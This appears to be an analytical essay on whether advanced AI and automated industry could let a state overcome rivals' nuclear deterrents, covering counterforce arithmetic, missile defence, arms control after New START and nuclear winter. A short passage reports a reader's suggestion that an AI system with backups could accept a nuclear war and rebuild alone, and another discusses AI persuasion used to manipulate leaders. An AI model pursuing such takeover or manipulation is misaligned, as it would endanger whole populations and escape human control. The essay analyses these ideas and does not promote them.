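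Some threats don't require delivering a weapon to the target. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state could threaten to set off a large stockpile on its own territory, since enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter. Pimpale considers bombs designed to spread as much radioactive fallout as possible. He estimates that they might kill between tens of thousands and millions of people in the leading country, depending on the number of bombs and how well people sheltered. Most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the country making the threat would suffer first and worst. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions biological weapons as another last resort. Other countries would have strong reasons to oppose such weapons, and some might impose sanctions, but a government facing the loss of its independence might build them anyway.

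### How a rival could respond during construction

New weapons have so far arrived slowly enough for rivals to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States had a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Each side would have been strongly tempted to attack before the balance changed further. A machine industry might create a similar gap, unless the rival used the construction period to make its forces harder to destroy.

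The rival's most obvious response is to build more warheads. In the worked example, doubling the arsenal from 600 to 1,200 would leave 60 survivors instead of 30. But 60 would also survive from the existing arsenal if the strike destroyed only 90 per cent of it. Successfully hiding 30 more warheads would therefore add as many survivors as building 600 more, so new submarines and dispersed launchers may matter more than the total number of warheads. The quickest response is to raise the alert level. Sending trucks out of their garrisons and submarines out of port takes days, and it removes the easy targets on which Pimpale's surprise attack depends.

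The rival could also prepare to launch on warning. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if AI makes it easier to locate nuclear weapons, every nuclear power will move closer to a hair-trigger alert and take more ambiguous warnings seriously. This would protect missiles in silos but make accidental war more likely. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that was not happening. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) also notes that the Soviet Union used a computer program to assess the risk of an American first strike, and that Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise later that year.

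A state could go further and make retaliation automatic. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Goldstein and Salib describe a version that would fire unless someone cancelled the launch sequence at regular intervals. A government could also let more officers launch without orders from the top. Either measure would make an attack on the leadership nearly pointless, but Goldstein and Salib warn that it would also increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Automation has supporters in stronger states too. *Out of the Loop Again* cites Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response based on AI because new weapons leave so little time to decide.

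Rivals can make these replies, or sabotage the first mover's AI or factories, before it has finished anything. Pimpale expects states to enlarge their arsenals and shorten their decision times as soon as they believe that AI may threaten their deterrents. A first mover could therefore make itself less safe for years while building the system meant to make it invulnerable.

A treaty would avoid much of this, but Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign one. Arms control has worked when both sides found the race expensive, but a state gains by continuing the race if its costs are falling faster than its rival's. Any agreement would have to offer the leader more than it expects to gain by waiting. Lieber and Press are doubtful for a different reason. Treaties that cut only nuclear weapons leave fewer targets for a disarming strike and do not limit the sensors and conventional weapons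 that would help carry it out.

### Russia and China since New START

New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. When the treaty expired in February 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, there were no treaties, informal understandings or negotiations on new limits, according to *Садитесь, тройка!*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

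Russia and the United States disagree about who should have kept the warhead limits in force. Russia offered to observe them for another year if the United States did too, and Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026) reports that, according to Russia, the United States never replied. The Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the United States for wanting to maintain its nuclear capability. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), from the same outlet, reports that the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen in November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but they announced no new limits.

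Neither Russia nor the United States appears to have loaded large numbers of extra warheads yet. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, published in November, cites estimates of roughly 1,800 deployed warheads on each side, about the same as in January. Outsiders may be slower to notice a change now that the treaty's inspections and data exchanges have ended.

China has changed its forces more. By the Pentagon's count, its stockpile grew by about 30 per cent a year, from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024. Growth then slowed, and SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. It would have to add at least 75 a year to reach 1,000 by 2030. China is also diversifying its forces. Zee News' *7 ठिकानों पर सीक्रेट कंस्ट्रक्शन, चीन में न्यूक्लियर साइट्स का सॉलिड एक्शन* reports findings by the Federation of American Scientists that China is putting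 longer-range missiles on its submarines, developing a new class of submarine and giving its bombers a nuclear role. China tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026.

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) draws on Chinese sources to argue that the size and shape of China's nuclear force have always followed its leaders' view of their main adversary. Many people in Washington instead see the buildup as an attempt to match the American arsenal. *Страх в Китай*, a Bulgarian report based on a New York Times investigation, says that Xi Jinping began the expansion about ten years ago so that enough weapons would survive a first strike. One would expect a rival worried about counterforce to respond this way. The expansion started well before Golden Dome and the current debate about AI, so neither can have caused it, though both may keep it going.

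The same investigation reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found growing concern that American AI could help to locate and destroy China's missiles. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's account, two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing fear that AI could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The investigation includes no official Chinese statement, and the studies do not show that AI can already find hidden missiles. But they suggest that China would respond before a missile defence was finished, and that fear for its smaller arsenal may make it less willing to accept limits.

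### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear states

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* applies these considerations to individual countries to assess whether the United States could overcome their deterrents with a large enough lead in AI. It argues that counterforce alone is unlikely to work, but that a partly successful strike combined with a defence could. It concludes more generally that nuclear weapons give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to develop AI and protect its forces better.

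Its answer for China is "Probably not". China has fewer warheads than Russia, but it has its own AI industry, so it could automate its factories, develop new weapons and use AI advisers to protect its leaders from manipulation. As long as the United States was unsure that a first strike would work, China would have time to protect its forces better, which would prolong the uncertainty. Pimpale's figures fit this view better than his title suggests. He puts the present American lead in AI at about seven months, and estimates that turning a sufficient lead into the ability to disarm a rival would take two to five years. China could reach the same level of AI long before the United States had finished building. That reasoning fails if AI research accelerates so sharply that a seven-month lead becomes enormous, as Kokotajlo thinks it might.

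Russia has far more warheads and more ways to deliver them, but the essay argues that it has almost no chance of competing in AI unless a country such as China supplies chips and models. The essay predicts that Russia will lose its economic influence as the leaders' automated industries grow, until it has little left but nuclear weapons. The United States might then defeat Russia without a strike by outlasting it, as it did the Soviet Union. This prediction is doubtful as a general rule, because North Korea is far poorer than Russia and has kept both its government and its weapons. Even if Russia's government collapsed, someone would still control the warheads.

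The essay also describes a gradual approach, in which the leader makes a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons offer little protection against this at first. Goldstein and Salib note that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for the United States were too low to make a nuclear threat credible. A leader with overwhelming conventional forces could win many such contests. But *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concedes that nobody can reliably predict which demand will provoke a nuclear war, since this may depend on a ruler's pride or fear of losing power.

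It describes the remaining nuclear states as much easier to overcome. They have fewer warheads and less varied forces, and most of them depend more on outside suppliers, as North Korea does on Chinese coal and food. The arithmetic supports this for the smallest arsenals. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of North Korea's 60 warheads, three would be left. On the table's assumptions, 165 interceptors would give a 90 per cent chance of stopping all three. The United States now has 44 in its main system.

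This verdict applies less well to Britain and France, because they rely on submarines. Britain's deterrent may consist of one vessel with about 40 warheads, and would survive only if an attacker failed to find it. France announced in March 2026 that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal, so an attacker would be less sure how many warheads it had to destroy. World domination would require dealing with all of these states. Alliances might bring several of them into the first war, and any that stayed out would see how the attack had worked while the first mover was still replacing the interceptors it had used.

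## How much retaliation an attacker would risk

Even with a good first strike and a good missile defence, the first mover's leaders could not rule out that some warheads would get through. Before attacking, they would have to decide how much damage they could accept and how sure they were that retaliation would not exceed it. Two governments with identical weapons might reach different decisions.

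### What counts as unacceptable damage

How much damage is unacceptable depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. Suppose that it values victory at *G*, and that each warhead that reaches its territory costs it *h*, both measured by what the attacker itself cares about. It has reason to attack only if it expects fewer warheads to arrive, on average, than

$$m^* = \frac{G}{h}$$

A government that counts every citizen's life has a very large *h*, so *m*\* may be a small fraction of one warhead. A ruler who cares only about being in control at the end has a much smaller *h* and might accept dozens.

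The table shows how this changes the defence an attacker needs against the 30 warheads that survived the strike in the earlier example, and against an intact arsenal of 600. It again assumes ten decoys per warhead and interceptors that hit half the time.

| Explosions accepted, on average | Interceptors, 30 warheads left | Interceptors, 600 warheads left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,970 | 85,800 |
| 1 | 1,650 | 66,000 |
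| 5 | 990 | 46,200 |
| 30 | 0 | 33,000 |

An attacker that will accept twice as many explosions needs only one fewer shot at each object. An attacker that would accept 30 explosions still needs 33,000 interceptors against an intact arsenal, but needs no defence after a successful first strike. If each warhead killed a million people, 30 would kill about 9 per cent of Americans, or 2 per cent of the population of China.

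A common-mode failure also matters less to an attacker who tolerates more losses. In the earlier example, such a failure added an average of 1.5 explosions, which is 15 times the limit in the first row of the table but less than a third of the limit in the third.

American officials tried to quantify unacceptable damage in the 1960s, when they had to decide how many weapons they needed to deter the Soviet Union. McNamara (1967), then secretary of defence, said in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech that the United States had to be able to damage an aggressor so badly that its society was "no longer viable in twentieth-century terms". According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog about nuclear weapons, he first took this to mean killing 25 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying two-thirds of Soviet industry, but later lowered the figures to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and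 half of industry.

The State Department's *Editorial Note* on this policy, which summarises a book by two former Pentagon analysts, describes the lower figures as a "judgment" by McNamara that the president and Congress accepted. The analysts' office had estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Using 200 warheads would raise those percentages to only 21 and 72, and further warheads would add even less damage for the money. The threshold therefore seems to reflect the cost of extra weapons as well as a view of what Soviet leaders feared.

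By the same estimates, a mediocre defence achieves little. Stopping half of 200 warheads would reduce deaths by less than a third and the loss of industry by less than a fifth. The office also concluded that a nuclear war would kill a very large number of people whether the United States defended no cities, 25 cities or about 52.

McNamara's figures are a poor guide to what would stop a first mover. He wanted enough weapons to deter any enemy in the worst plausible case. A first mover would be choosing whether to start a war it could avoid, so the prospect of losing one city might be enough to deter its leaders.

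Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The other school, called damage limitation, has long shaped American policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. Winter-Levy says that how much damage is unacceptable is a political question that nobody can settle in advance, because the answer depends on the stakes and on the psychology of particular leaders.

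### Attackers that would accept more

A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI system could tolerate far more damage than any human government. Its computers could be in many places, and it could restore lost copies of itself from backups. It might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild without opposition.

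The essay's author replied that the lead an attacker needs depends on what it values. An attacker that cares mainly about the distant future, recovers easily and tolerates risk can strike with a fairly small lead. A democratic United States would need to be almost certain of winning with almost no losses. The author places authoritarian governments between the two.

Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disarm all rivals without "unacceptable damage in return". By that definition, a ruthless government could have the advantage when a more humane one with the same forces did not, and a change of leader could suddenly create it.

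*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also raises the concern that once machines do the work and fight the wars, a state will no longer need its citizens for either, so leaders who are safe themselves will have less reason to protect everyone else. The paper considers this more likely to lead to reckless bargaining, for instance over resources, than to a deliberate attempt to win a nuclear war.

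Even a ruler who cared nothing for the population would have reason to be cautious. Warheads can kill the ruler, the ruler's family and the officials who keep the regime in power, and a badly damaged state might fall to a rebellion or to a third country. Unmanned forces would reduce the risk of rebellion, because they can keep order without loyal soldiers. An AI system of the kind the reader described would face fewer of these risks, provided that its backups and enough of its factories survived.

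### Rebuilding after a thousand warheads

A first mover might try to make a nuclear attack survivable instead of preventing it. In an online discussion in 2023, one writer argued that a country with AI able to do every industrial job could survive 1,000 warheads. Its robots would multiply until there were factories on nearly every square kilometre. The country would accept some inefficiency so that every step of production happened in more than one place. After an attack, radiation-resistant robots would clear the rubble and other machines would install prefabricated replacements. The factories would also make indoor farms to feed the people, who would live in bunkers.

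An attacker could limit its factory losses by spreading the factories over a large area. If each warhead wrecked everything within 6 kilometres, 1,000 would wreck about 113,000 square kilometres, or 1.2 per cent of a country the size of the United States. Factories that were spread evenly and doubled once a year would make up the loss in about six days. By contrast, in the American studies of the 1960s, 100 warheads could destroy more than half of Soviet industry because so much of it was in a few cities.

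But an attacker would again aim at the scarcest plants. To survive 1,000 warheads, the network would need more than 1,000 sites for every essential step, or enough spare parts to last until it could rebuild. This is easy for machine shops and solar panels. Spreading advanced chip production across that many sites would probably be very inefficient, because today's plants are enormous and need very specialised equipment. Spreading factories out would also do little to protect them from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which can damage electrical equipment over a very wide area.

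People are harder to disperse than factories, since most of them live on a few per cent of the land. A critic in the same discussion thought bunkers could do little to keep society from collapsing after a nuclear war, because food and its supply chains matter most. The critic thought feeding a whole country in those conditions would take biotechnology far beyond anything we know.

Indoor farming relies on known biology but needs a great deal of power. People consume food energy at a rate of about 100 watts each. If indoor farms turn 1 per cent of their electricity into food, each person needs 10 kilowatts, so 340 million Americans need 3.4 million megawatts, roughly seven times what the United States generates now. A fully grown machine industry could supply that, but a young one could not, and the power stations would also have to survive the attack. Storing grain would be much simpler,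 since five years' supply for the same population, at 2,000 calories a day, is about one American maize harvest.

Shelters protect only the people who are inside when the warheads arrive. An order to take shelter would warn the rival and remove the surprise the first strike depends on. The government could hold regular drills until its rival stopped reacting to them, but the rival might instead raise its alert level during every drill.

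The writers also disagreed about timing. The supporter expected AI able to do most robotic work within five to 20 years. A third participant thought it would be nearer to 20, and said that people underestimate how long it takes to build things, even with machines. This writer also wondered whether a country could convert so much land and material to factories without provoking a revolt, and whether growth would stay exponential for long enough. A network that starts with 1,000 sites and doubles every year would need about 13 years to put one on every square kilometre of the United States. The supporter accepted that each doubling might take months or years, but thought that any slowdown would come only after the country had built enough to upset the balance of power.

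The critic also questioned why a country so far ahead would attack. It would have economic and political ways of getting what it wanted, and a war would destroy the supply chains and information its lead in AI depended on. The supporter agreed that economic superiority was the better short-term aim, but thought a country still needed an answer to rivals who threatened to use nuclear weapons to stop it from building superintelligence.

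### Nuclear winter

A first strike might also harm the attacker even without retaliation. Nuclear explosions over cities start enormous fires. If the soot rises above the weather, rain cannot wash it out, so it stays up for years and blocks sunlight around the world. In the resulting nuclear winter, temperatures drop and crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces the argument over whether the climate effects of a nuclear attack would harm the attacker. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan reasoned that even an unanswered American strike on communist countries could endanger the United States, which scientists now call "self-assured destruction". Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that the effects were too uncertain to predict. Since 2007, university scientists using newer climate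 models have found that a war between the United States and Russia, even with today's smaller arsenals, could make the Earth as cold as it was in the coldest part of the last Ice Age.

Scientists at the American weapons laboratories still dispute how severe the cooling would be. Ross thinks their employers' interest in keeping a first strike credible has shaped their judgement, though he agrees that many of the uncertainties are real. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which did no modelling of its own, found uncertainties that add up at every step, from how much of a modern city would burn to how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. It also notes that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist today. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

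Soot also damages the ozone layer, which lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing climate simulations to estimate extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. It compares a war between India and Pakistan that produces 5 million tonnes of soot with one between the United States and Russia that produces 150 million.

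The danger to the first mover depends heavily on what it hits. Two warheads at each of China's roughly 320 silos would produce about 640 explosions, between the 400 and 2,000 in the committee's two larger scenarios. But silos in empty country have little around them to burn, so those explosions might produce much less soot than the same number over cities. Pimpale's proposed strike with small, accurate warheads would reduce the fires further. Attacks on command centres, ports and mobile launchers near towns would increase them, as would any retaliation that got through.

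During a nuclear winter, a self-replicating industry could run indoor farms, which would protect the first mover's own people better than ordinary farming could. However, much of the industry's power would probably come from sunlight, and soot from the fires would reduce that power when the farms needed it most. The first mover's allies would have no such protection, and a government that starved them would have to rule a hostile world afterwards. Nuclear winter is therefore a strong reason not to burn cities and a weaker reason not to attack silos.

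### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the fullest case that leaders would not attack even with very good AI. They begin by pointing out that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. A state can't practise destroying every enemy submarine, and testing a cyberattack on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a war. The state would have to test the cyberattack on a model of the network, which would only be as good as its knowledge of some of the world's best-kept secrets. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and risk the country on that belief.

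They also argue that an almost completely successful attack would still be a disaster for the attacker. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a summary of the interview, says that Russia or China could do vast damage to the United States with just 5 per cent of its arsenal. That is 30 warheads for China, as in the earlier example, and about 90 currently deployed warheads for Russia. Killing a country's leaders might not stop it from launching these weapons. British submarines, for instance, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

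A simple rule shows how much confidence leaders would need. Let success be worth *G*, as before, let failure cost *C*, and let doing nothing cost *W*. Attacking is better than waiting only if the chance of success *q* satisfies

$$q > \frac{C-W}{C+G}$$

If failure is 20 times as bad as success is good, and the attacker loses nothing by waiting, *q*, the chance of success, has to be above 95.2 per cent to justify attacking. Suppose the plan has five parts, such as finding the submarines and delaying the order to retaliate, all of which have to work. If each has an independent 99 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has a 95.1 per cent chance, which is just too low. Without rehearsals, it is hard to see how anyone could justify even the 99 per cent estimate for each part.

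Under this rule, fear could also make leaders reckless. If they think waiting is half as bad as failure, because a rival will soon attack or overtake them, the chance of success they need falls from 95 to 48 per cent. Winter-Levy thinks leaders will usually judge that waiting is less bad than that. They know what a nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows what life would be like if another state won the race for advanced AI.

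Institutions are a further obstacle. Winter-Levy expects that even if the technology arrived overnight, armed forces would need much longer to test it, rewrite their plans and train for thousands of steps without alarming the rival. The Modern War Institute cites Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread. This argument is stronger for a sudden breakthrough than for the industrial scenario, in which the first mover spends years building its forces and can prepare its institutions at the same time.

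Finally, Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that technical superiority brings political control, and point to the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Their main historical evidence for restraint is the American nuclear monopoly. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not want another war or to be seen as the aggressor, and thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

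The monopoly would be better evidence of restraint if the United States could have won such a war easily. According to declassified figures, it had only nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Most yielded around 20 kilotons. The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield, roughly as the yield to the power of two-thirds, so 50 such bombs could destroy about as much area as four one-megaton warheads. Later Pentagon studies assumed that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15 per cent of the Soviet population. Bombers would also have had to get through Soviet air defences, and the Soviet army could have invaded western Europe.

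The United States therefore had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world and still did not clearly have a decisive strategic advantage. It may have held back as much because it was too weak as because it thought attacking was wrong. The precedent suggests that leaders will not start a world war for an uncertain gain, but we cannot infer from it what they would do if they had thousands of warheads, a working missile defence and an army of machines whose losses voters would not mourn.

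A monopoly on advanced AI would also be harder to recognise than a nuclear one. In 1949 American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, but some senior American officials still refused to believe that their country's monopoly had ended. The Modern War Institute points out that such filters cannot detect a superintelligence. A first mover might not know when its lead had become large enough, or whether a rival had already caught up.

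### When AI progress outruns adaptation

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for very fast AI progress, because rivals become vulnerable for a time if the leader turns new AI into military advantage faster than they can protect their forces. Winter-Levy cites Cold War research that found the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them. The delay gave the US Navy an advantage for a time between the 1960s and the 1980s, though never enough for a disarming strike.

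He thinks the most dangerous windows might be those that go unnoticed. If better AI let the United States find mobile launchers in satellite data it already collects, China might have no sign that anything had changed. An industrial build-up gives more warning, because rivals can see new satellites in orbit and sensors spreading through the oceans.

Slow institutions do not clearly favour either side in such a window. The leader's armed forces need time to use what the AI has made possible, but the rival's also need time to move launchers, build decoys and change their procedures. The leader knows when the contest began, which is an advantage. It also has an incentive to act before the window closes, even if its plan is not ready. Lalwani therefore wants governments to take fast progress seriously even if they think it unlikely, and to bring AI experts and nuclear experts together before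 it happens.

### Many small demands

A first mover could avoid a single enormous gamble by making many small demands over time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives Taiwan as an example. The United States could build up overwhelming conventional forces and use propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over the island would end in humiliating defeat. It could also carry out automated attacks on China's industry and military research, each small enough that it could deny responsibility. Every success would widen the lead and make the next demand harder to refuse.

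This approach doesn't require a perfect strike, or missile defence at the start. The first mover can watch how its rival reacts to each demand and stop if the reaction is worse than expected. It can also build its missile defence in small steps, because no single launch of interceptors is reason enough for the rival to go to war.

But small risks accumulate. If each demand has a chance *r* of provoking a nuclear response, the chance that at least one of *k* demands does so is

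$$1-(1-r)^k$$

If each demand carries a 2 per cent risk of retaliation, 20 demands carry a total risk of 33 per cent. The risk per demand probably also rises, because later demands come closer to things a government will not give up. Winter-Levy says that nuclear weapons make such contests depend less on who is stronger than on who is more willing to risk a nuclear war. The weaker state usually cares more when the survival of its regime or control of its territory is at stake.

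It is hard to predict when the series becomes too dangerous because, as *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes, a leader might absorb a great deal of harm and then react violently to a small insult. The rival's leaders may not know their own limit until they reach it. They also have a reason to keep it vague, since a first mover that knew exactly where the limit was could go right up to it.

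A rival that foresees the whole series of demands should resist early, while it still can. It may resist the first demand as strongly as it would the final one, and risk war over an issue that matters little in itself. The first mover could promise to stop after one concession, but its growing strength makes the promise hard to believe.

AI might help the first mover to predict or manipulate its rival's decisions. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on someone without help, but less well on a leader whose own AI advisers can point out the manipulation. Those advisers have the advantages of being trusted and of arguing for the truth. A prediction about a nuclear decision would also be very hard to check, because no nuclear-armed state has faced a series of demands like this.

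### A rival that doubts its own deterrent

All of this is more dangerous if the rival no longer trusts its ability to retaliate. Horowitz (2026) finds in the *Texas National Security Review* that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed. A first mover that weakens its rival's confidence therefore gives the rival a reason to use AI in these ways.

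Ordinary precautions can be dangerous too. Winter-Levy notes that launchers are more likely to have accidents when they drive faster to avoid being found, and that forces are harder to control when they cut radio traffic to avoid interception. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to fill perceived gaps in their deterrents, partly with tactical weapons they regard as "more usable" in a regional war.

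The Modern War Institute suggests that if AI-assisted deception leaves all sides unsure how many weapons would survive an attack, states may build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but may also be less tempted to strike first. This uncertainty gives the first mover another reason to wait, but it reassures the rival only as long as the rival thinks the first mover is uncertain too.

The rival's precautions can change how far the first mover can go without starting a nuclear war. A state confident that its submarines would survive an attack can ignore a minor cyberattack or wait for more information. A state that has shortened its decision times or automated its launch orders may not be able to. North Korea said in 2022 that if an attack endangered the command system of its nuclear forces, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". Against a state with that rule,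 even a deniable attack on a communications network could start a nuclear war, which the first mover had chosen small steps to avoid.
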